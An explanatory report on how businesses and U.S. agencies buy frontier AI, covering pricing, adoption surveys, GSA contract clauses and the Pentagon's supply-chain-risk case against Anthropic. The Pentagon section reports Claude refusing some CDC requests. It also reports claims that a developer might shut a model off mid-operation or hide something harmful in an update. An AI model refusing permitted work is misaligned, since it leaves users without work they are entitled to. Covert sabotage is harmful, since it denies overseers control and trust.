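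The ventures put developers in direct competition with consultants (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*). But the two industries also need each other. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini invested in OpenAI's venture, OpenAI is putting $150 million into a network of consulting partners, and IBM began offering OpenAI's models through its own consultants in August 2026, according to *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner 2026).

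These advisers' interests may differ from the customer's. An engineer from the OpenAI Deployment Company is unlikely to recommend Claude, or to conclude that the customer does not need AI. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and a private equity firm that owns shares in both the venture and a potential customer may profit when that customer hires the venture. The advice may still be good, since the firm also loses money if the system fails, but a customer would be wise to have someone independent measure the results.

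### What large firms use it for

Writing software is the leading business use of frontier AI. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex may work for hours, so they probably account for a large share of the tokens that big companies buy. Code also suits AI because a firm can check much of it automatically, whereas it has no equivalent way to test whether a marketing plan is good. An agent can run the tests that programmers write, read the errors and try again.

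Counting firms equally, regardless of how much they spend, gives a different picture. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special U.S. Census Bureau survey, found that from November 2025 to January 2026, 57% of businesses using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales.

Few customers publish measured results, perhaps partly because OpenAI's standard agreement forbids either company to speak publicly about the relationship without the other's written permission. The best-documented case is the Spanish bank BBVA, which had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to a BBVA manager whom 赵 cites.

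The improvement is large and came from a better design as well as the model. But the tool is still wrong in a fifth of cases, so BBVA presumably needs people to check the tool's conclusions. The bank is also a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company and benefits if the story attracts other customers.

Boston Children's Hospital uses AI to combine patients' genetic data with medical literature and suggest diagnoses. On its business page, OpenAI reports more than 40 rare conditions diagnosed, next to a quotation from the hospital's chief innovation officer. These diagnoses may matter more to the families than any time saved. However, the count does not show how many cases the hospital tried, or how many its doctors would have solved anyway.

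### Small businesses take what is on offer

A firm with eight employees rarely has a lawyer or a security specialist on staff. Its owner accepts the standard terms online or starts using an AI feature that appears in software the firm already has.

Developers now sell products that connect directly to that software. Anthropic launched a package for small firms on May 13, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, the package connects Claude to products such as QuickBooks for accounting, PayPal for payments and Microsoft's office software, and includes 15 ready-made routines. One compares the firm's bank position with expected payments, forecasts its cash for the next 30 days and drafts reminders to customers who have not paid.

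Half of the small-business owners in an Anthropic survey named data security as their biggest hesitation about AI. The company responded with protections that don't require a specialist to set up. Claude cannot show an employee a file that the employee could not already open, and it asks for approval before it sends, posts or pays anything. The owner can also approve a whole job and let it run to the end, so the approval step catches mistakes only if a busy person reads each request carefully.

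Anthropic and OpenAI both teach small-business owners to use their products. Anthropic offers a free online course with PayPal. It also took a half-day workshop to ten places, with room for 100 local business leaders at each, and gave attendees a month of its Max subscription. OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) describes a programme of online classes, in-person events and special offers from software companies. OpenAI found that 78% of participants at earlier events built a working AI routine within a day, and that 42% saved more than five hours a week. These people had chosen to attend an AI workshop, so other owners may well save less.

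Small firms also receive weaker legal protection. OpenAI promises to cover copyright claims over a model's output for API and Enterprise customers, but does not mention the Business plan that smaller firms buy. A design studio on that plan might have to defend such a claim itself, although OpenAI still covers claims that the service itself infringes someone's rights.

The limit on liability also affects small businesses more. A firm with ten Premium seats at $100 each per month pays OpenAI $12,000 a year. If an agent sent $40,000 to the wrong account, the firm could recover at most $12,000 from OpenAI under the ordinary limit. It would probably recover nothing, because OpenAI makes users responsible for its agents' actions and payments. A large company might absorb that loss or negotiate a higher limit.

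Small customers benefit from some of what large customers demand. They use the same models, and by default Anthropic does not train on data from either its Team plan, which suits small groups, or its Enterprise plan. When a developer fixes a security fault for a bank, it usually fixes it for small customers too. But a small firm spending $12,000 has no leverage to get anything large customers don't want, because losing its business would make little difference to the developer.

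### How many firms use AI?

The best regular measure of business AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses with employees, from a group of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the data by the consultant Kent Applied. Firms seem to be adopting AI slightly faster than they planned. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months.

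Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to October 4, 2026 for each size of firm:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to 19 employees, perhaps because an owner with three employees can just start using an AI assistant, while people at a firm of 15 have to agree on it first.

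Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", which left out a good deal of office work. It now asks about any business function, and the figures from before and after that change are not comparable. Since October 19, 2026, it has used the term "Super Intelligence" in the question, as an executive order requires, with a note that this was formerly called AI. The figures above predate the new name. They cover every kind of AI, including older kinds such as voice recognition, so a firm that answers yes may not be a customer of any frontier developer.

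### Why other surveys give higher figures

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The U.S. Census Bureau's figure at about that time was below 20%.

Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. Most U.S. businesses are tiny, so a plain percentage of firms mainly describes tiny firms. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the percentage rises when they count for more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI, but 32% when it weighted each firm by its number of employees. A survey that samples many large firms will therefore report more use than the Census Bureau does, even if everyone answers truthfully.

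Surveys of workers also give higher figures than surveys of firms. By November 2025, 41% of U.S. workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, for their jobs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Some of them probably used their own accounts without telling their employer. The period a survey asks about matters too, because a manager who tried an assistant in the spring may say the firm uses AI but would have to answer no if asked only about the last two weeks.

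Developers' own counts cover different groups. OpenAI advertises more than 2 million business customers, but does not limit the count to the United States. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the country used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Many of them may fall outside the Census survey because they have no employees or no business yet. OpenAI has an interest in reporting large numbers, but both counts may still be accurate.

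### Does it pay?

There is much less evidence on the returns from AI than on its use. Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives they surveyed how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

This is a large survey by researchers at central banks and universities, who do not sell AI. However, executives may not notice a small change in productivity, and a survey cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to a firm over three years. The paper also dates from February 2026 and was revised in March, before the year's strongest agents went on sale.

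Low use explains some of the result. An executive who used AI to do three hours' work in 1.5 hours would save about 4% of a 40-hour week, which wouldn't show up in the company's accounts. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% on average, increasing output by 0.8% and reducing jobs by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to increase jobs at their firms by 0.5%.

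A 1.4% gain could easily pay for a subscription. If a firm's 1,000 employees each produce $150,000 of value a year, the gain is worth $2.1 million, while 1,000 seats at $30 a month cost $360,000 a year. Agents billed by the token, and the engineers who install them, can cost far more. If the same firm spent $5 million a year on them, it would need a gain of about 3.3% to break even.

Customers' spending is also evidence that they benefit from AI. Anthropic's revenue from metered use has grown very quickly, and many of those customers can leave at short notice, so they presumably think the product is worth paying for. They could be mistaken, or spending out of fear of falling behind. A developer has a reason to make its product look impressive when customers cannot measure their gains, but if customers learn to measure them, the developer has to make the product useful, which includes making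 it reliable.

### How hard is it to change supplier?

A firm that uses a model through an API for one simple task can switch to another developer quickly. Its programmers send the text to the new model, adjust the instructions and repeat their tests. A firm that buys through a cloud marketplace may not need a new supplier account. Code is also fairly easy to carry over, because the customer owns it and software that Claude wrote keeps running if the firm stops using Claude.

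A small firm may also find it easy. Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, takes part in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's small-business programmes, so a shop that uses QuickBooks can probably connect its accounts to either company's assistant.

Switching developers becomes harder once a firm has built its work around one. The firm has to reconnect every database and review every permission. Agents are the hardest part to switch because their instructions and checks are tailored to how a particular model behaves, and another model may make different mistakes with the same instructions. Employees have also learned what to ask the current model and when to distrust its answers. The OpenAI Deployment Company designs its systems around abilities it expects OpenAI's future models to have, so the customer benefits from that design only if it stays with OpenAI.

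Volume discounts also discourage customers from switching, because moving only part of their work can raise their total bill. Suppose a firm's work would cost $10 million a year at list price, but the firm pays $8 million because it committed to a large volume. At renewal, a rival offers to take over half of the work for $3.4 million, $600,000 less than the firm now pays for that half. If the firm loses its discount by moving that half, the cost of the other half rises from $4 million to $5 million, and the total bill rises to $8.4 million. The firm saves money only if it moves everything, which is a much bigger job.

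When customers can leave easily, a developer has to keep winning them with better models, lower prices and fewer failures. That rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as protecting their data and not deleting their files. Strict rules can also lose the developer business, because a customer that dislikes a rule can leave the same week. Customers have little reason to switch over harm to third parties, which they do not pay for and may never hear about.

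When customers cannot leave easily, the developer's income is steadier, so it risks less by delaying a new model or keeping an unpopular limit. But it also has less reason to fix faults and more room to raise prices at renewal. Deep connections to customers' systems also make a model harder to withdraw if the developer later finds something dangerous in it. Withdrawing a chat assistant annoys its users, but withdrawing the model behind an insurer's claims desk could stop the insurer from paying claims, so the developer would face far more pressure to leave it running.

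## How do civilian government agencies buy it?

Federal agencies have less freedom than large companies in how they buy. They must usually let suppliers compete for a contract, and they cannot spend more than Congress has given them. Buying a new kind of software can therefore take a long time, even when staff could sign up for it online in minutes.

The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the government's purchasing and oversees federal contracts for more than $126 billion of products and services. Many of these are sold through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts whose main terms GSA has already negotiated, so agencies can order without negotiating from scratch. Through its OneGov programme, GSA also negotiates technology deals directly with the products' makers on behalf of all agencies.

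### Frontier AI for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced OneGov deals with the three main frontier developers at prices close to zero. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency. According to GSA, Anthropic offered Claude at the same price to all three branches of government for up to a year. Google offered Gemini for Government for $0.47 per agency, which GSA said included image and video generation, enterprise search and tools for building agents.

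Wilkinson gives the price of Claude as $1 per user, but GSA announced it as $1 per agency. An agency with 80,000 staff would have paid $80,000 at Wilkinson's price and $1 at GSA's. Both are far less than the $28.8 million a year that 80,000 seats would cost at $30 a month.

GSA wanted agencies to be able to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", as Laura Stanton, the acting head of its contracting arm, said when GSA announced OpenAI's renewal. Anthropic said it was removing barriers for public servants. The developers also had commercial reasons. After a year of use, an agency faces the same switching costs as a business, and it has a further reason to stay because it has already approved the product's security. Once one developer offered its product for $1, few agencies would probably have tried a rival's at full price.

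Charging a nominal price also costs the developer less than the list price suggests. Suppose an agency's staff use tokens worth $600,000 a year at list price. At Anthropic's average running cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a free year would cost the developer about $90,000. If the agency then renews at 40% off and uses the same amount, it pays $360,000 a year, which leaves the developer $270,000 after running costs. The developer recovers the cost of the free year in four months, not counting what it spent on sales and technical support.

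### The prices that came next

OpenAI was the first to charge by use. Its new deal took effect on October 1, 2026, and gives agencies 50% off token prices through the end of 2028. There is no access fee or minimum order. Agencies can buy from OpenAI directly, through a reseller or through a cloud marketplace.

Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, to October 31. Four days before the offer ended, GSA announced a replacement that takes 40% off token prices, again with no minimum. If the discounts apply to standard prices, an agency pays $20 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $24 for Claude Fable 5.2. A business without a discount pays $40 for either.

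Google kept its old price of 47 cents. Its offer ran out on Sunday, November 15, and two days later GSA's website showed the same deal with a new end date of February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The package still includes 20% off Google's cloud services. Google declined to comment on why it extended the deal, but it can pay for the discount out of advertising profits, and an agency that adopts Gemini may buy more of its cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic must now persuade agencies to pay by the token while Google still charges 47 cents.

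The new deals are unusually generous to agencies, which get 40% or 50% off and can stop at any time. Private firms normally have to commit to a minimum spend to get a discount. A developer with fixed computing bills would prefer that commitment, but OpenAI and Anthropic may be counting on agencies to keep buying without it.

Unpredictable token bills are harder on agencies than on companies. A company whose bill doubles can move money from elsewhere or accept a lower profit. An agency has a fixed appropriation, so it may have to cut off its staff's access before the end of the year. If its contract has no minimum spend, it can at least cut back without a penalty.

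### Did the deals save $1.4 billion?

GSA attributes about $1.4 billion of OneGov's $1.68 billion in reported savings to its AI agreements. It also reports that the agreements expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

GSA does not say what it assumed agencies would otherwise have paid when it calculated the savings. The savings come to $400 per employee, close to the yearly cost of a business seat at $33 a month. GSA may have multiplied a list price by the number of people who could use the tools, though the match could be a coincidence.

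How much a $1 deal saves depends on what the agency would otherwise have bought. If an agency with 10,000 employees would have bought a seat for everyone at a list price of $400 per year, the deal saves $4 million. If it would have bought only 1,000 seats, the deal saves $400,000. If it would have bought none, the deal saves nothing, although staff gain a useful tool. Few agencies would have paid full price for every employee in the first year of a new product, so the deals probably saved far less than $1.4 billion.

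The federal government has only about two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service, so GSA's count of employees must include other groups, such as military personnel, or count some people more than once. It also includes everyone with access, whether or not they have ever opened the program.

Savings under the new deals should be easier to check, because an agency's bill will show how many tokens it used and what they would have cost without the discount. But a developer that expects every agency to get 40% off has less reason to keep its list price low.

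### The health department and Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its whole workforce access to Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic made its $1 offer. On October 19, 2026, 12 days before the $1 price expired, HHS announced plans to give Anthropic a new contract without open competition. HHS called the contract a "limited continuity of services award" to cover the period until it could hold a competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

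The government can buy from a single source when only one supplier can meet its needs. HHS argued that only Claude met its needs because it had to continue its existing Claude deployment. But ChatGPT and Gemini offer much the same functions as those HHS listed: chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access for applications and administrative controls.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude. She said that if HHS found switching too troublesome or expensive, it had negotiated badly despite many warnings about lock-in. She did not consider avoiding trouble a normal reason to skip competition.

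HHS has a reasonable defence, since its staff had used Claude for ten months and withdrawing it on October 31 without a replacement would have disrupted their work. It also plans to choose several suppliers by competition later. But it knew from the start that the $1 price was temporary, and the extra month gave it more time to prepare.

The department has also shown that it can change supplier when it has to. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, ran a chatbot called Elsa on Claude. Earlier in 2026 it began moving Elsa to Gemini, after the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. So HHS seems to depend on a supplier only because switching is costly and inconvenient.

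HHS's case shows how a promotional price can lead to a paid contract without a competition, but HHS is only one department. Wilkinson says agencies in general are contending with dependence on promotional prices, and GSA's promise to ensure "continued access" as the offers expire suggests that it shares the concern. GSA's deal with Anthropic, announced eight days after the HHS notice, at least gave HHS a published discount to insist on.

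### The contract clause

GSA negotiates contract terms as well as price. Since October 19, 2026, it has had a standard clause for buying large language models, 552.239-7001 in the GSAR, the agency's acquisition regulation. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before the formal rulemaking, and planned to add it to the Schedule contracts in November.

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only for its own internal work. The clause overrides a contractor's own policies or terms of service where they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. By contrast, a business customer of OpenAI or Anthropic normally starts from the developer's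 terms.

The main duties concern how the model behaves. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes four of them:

- The contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.
- The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.
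- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful or capable.

Few private customers get anything like this required notice of changes to a model. A developer that loosened a safeguard without announcing it publicly would still have to tell its federal customers within a week, and the news might well spread from there. But the developer does not need permission for the change and does not have to reverse it. It may also have to report adding a safeguard, because one that caused the model to refuse work it used to do might count as making the model less capable.

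The right to suspend adds little to the new OneGov deals, because an agency with no minimum spend can already stop using the model whenever it likes. It matters more in a contract with a fixed commitment, where the contractor would otherwise expect payment. A formal suspension might also make other agencies wary of the same product.

### From "any lawful Government purpose" to the scope of the contract

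GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much harsher on developers. Released in March, it contained an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The draft gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the draft would override vendors' safety policies. Another firm, Burr & Forman, pointed out that it came out shortly after Anthropic's public break with the Pentagon.

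The draft would not have removed every limit. Developers restrict a model partly by training it to refuse certain requests and partly by surrounding it with rules and filters. The draft did not require them to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A model trained to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent would presumably have kept refusing. But a developer could not have relied on its usage policy to stop an agency from screening benefit claimants in a way that the policy forbade but the law allowed.

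Contractors objected. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and dropped the clause from its next update of the Schedule, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The second draft, published in June, removed the broad licence. Under it, the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only with the features the developer sold commercially, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council, an association of contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes (PSC, 2026).

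The broad licence does not appear to have returned in the final version. Will lists the changes GSA made after June, and none of them restores it. Other terms changed as follows:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that handle government data, except in common products such as word processors | AI the government is buying, including AI-enabled document tools |
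| Political neutrality | Bars "ideological dogmas", naming diversity, equity and inclusion | Bars "ideological dogmas" without naming any | Asks for reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system if the government ends the contract for cause | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contractor pays up to a cap, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Contractor pays up to 25% of the order |

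Most of the changes favour contractors, though the right to suspend became broader. An agency could still ask for an "any lawful use" term in its own contracts. If a developer agrees to a scope of work that its usage policy forbids, it might struggle to enforce the policy afterwards, because the clause overrides conflicting policies.

### Who is responsible for someone else's model?

Many agencies use a frontier model through another company's software. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the firm would have had to vouch for the developer of the underlying model, even though it could not negotiate the developer's standard online terms.

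Larger firms made a similar complaint about the June draft. Palantir, which sells data software to many agencies, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The chip maker Nvidia objected on behalf of those who publish models for anyone to download, because these publishers may never see government data. Some companies warned that they might seek government work outside GSA, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

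GSA conceded part of this in the final clause, which passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but the standard for vetting its suppliers is "best efforts." The 200-person firm would still have to check its developer, which has little reason to answer a small customer's questions unless many other customers ask them too.

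### Accuracy and politics

A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA cut the list of principles from its contract clause, but contractors must still supply documents about them on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content".

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject a model whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves a little room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though much less than the drafts did. Both spoke to Will for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

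Their concern is reasonable because the clause gives the government wide discretion and does not define its tests. Under the March draft, the government need not disclose its test data or methods. An accuracy test with known answers would push developers to make better models, but one with secret questions and no published standard could push them to guess what officials want to hear. Secrecy still has a proper use, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

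### States, cities and tribes

State, local and tribal governments can also use OpenAI's new discount, so a small city doesn't have to negotiate its own. Anthropic's 40% discount is for federal agencies. In October 2026, Google began offering federal, state and local agencies a preview of Gemini agents for government services. Outside such offers, each state sets its own purchasing rules, so a developer may face dozens of different sets of terms. When buying AI, a town with 30 employees is in much the same position as a small business.

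### What agencies reward

A developer that wants federal customers needs security authorisation first. Agencies rely on FedRAMP, a government programme that assesses the security of cloud services. Its High level is for the most sensitive unclassified work, and GSA mentioned that level when it announced both the Claude and the Gemini deals. Like the audits that businesses ask for, FedRAMP covers the protection of data and systems, not dangerous capabilities. The process also takes time and money, which large developers can spare more easily than new ones.

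Price is the next consideration, and the lack of minimum commitments keeps developers under pressure to hold it down. In principle, an agency can move its work each month to whichever model is cheapest. HHS's experience suggests that many agencies will not bother to switch. If so, a developer that got in first with a $1 offer has an advantage over one with a slightly better product or stricter safeguards.

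Agencies also reward compliance with their terms, which can help or harm safety. The duty to report weakened guardrails gives developers a reason to keep them in place. But the March draft would have penalised a developer for holding to its usage policy, and GSA removed that penalty only after suppliers complained. The suppliers had some leverage because civilian agencies bring them little revenue. Even if agencies had paid the full $1.4 billion that GSA says they saved, and in a single year, that would be little more than 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a year at their third-quarter pace. Either company could afford to lose these sales over a term it objected to, provided that the government did not also discourage its other customers from buying.

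## What happened when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on use?

GSA dropped its demand for "any lawful use" of AI models after contractors complained. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made the same demand and did not withdraw it. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Two courts have since reached opposite results.

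### From contract to ban

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 Anthropic began supplying them with Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial one. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could identify and attack a target without a person making the decision.

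The Pentagon accepted these terms for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

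Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

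Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

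On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, described Anthropic in a memorandum as an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should control a model in a military operation?

The Pentagon has said it does not want mass surveillance or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to letting a supplier decide the matter. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know beforehand that it will work, and can be less sure of that if the supplier reserves a right to object.

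The Pentagon cited three incidents to support its case. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In December, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put before the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

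These incidents are weaker evidence than they appear. The disease agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in the overseas operation. The phone call is the most troubling of the three, because a commander with ten minutes to act cannot wait for a company's lawyers. But Anthropic offered the call as a way around the bans, so the limits would have been stricter without it.

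Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he sees a serious operational risk when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Anthropic based its case on its knowledge of Claude. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation. It also offered several times to help the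 Pentagon move to another supplier.

The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic could sabotage a military system. Anthropic showed that it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model already running on military systems. It therefore had no technical means to enforce the bans in Claude Gov's policy, which were contractual promises. The government first warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in the next version.

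A developer could in theory hide a change in a new version of its model, since it trains each one. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test new models before using them, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss such a change. Other AI developers and many ordinary software suppliers could also hide something in an update, so this risk alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

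### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that define a supply-chain risk in similar words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
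| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology in federal agencies' supply chains |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included Michael's memorandum, which said that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for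 intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

Lin set aside the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Government lawyers had conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit let the other designation stand in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, said the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. They found that it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favours regulating AI. They also held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

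The judges differed most over the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law targets hostile states and other bad actors, so "manipulate" must involve bad intent. The majority gave the word a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to allow something. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and it denies a function when Claude refuses one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes. (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.)

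Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so in her view the law did not apply to the company.

Henderson's reading of the sentence seems better. When a law lists sabotage and malicious code and then adds "or otherwise manipulate", the added phrase more naturally means other acts of the same kind. The majority's reading would also cover every frontier developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. But the majority has a reasonable point about who should judge military risk, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the dangers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

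The two rulings are compatible because they apply laws with different wording. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. For example, an aircraft maker may use Claude to write advertisements but not software for a fighter jet.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not decided by November 20, when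 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

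OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and then published some of the contract's language, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After critics objected that the surveillance terms were too loose, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept some practical control by supplying its models only through the cloud and running its own safety filters.

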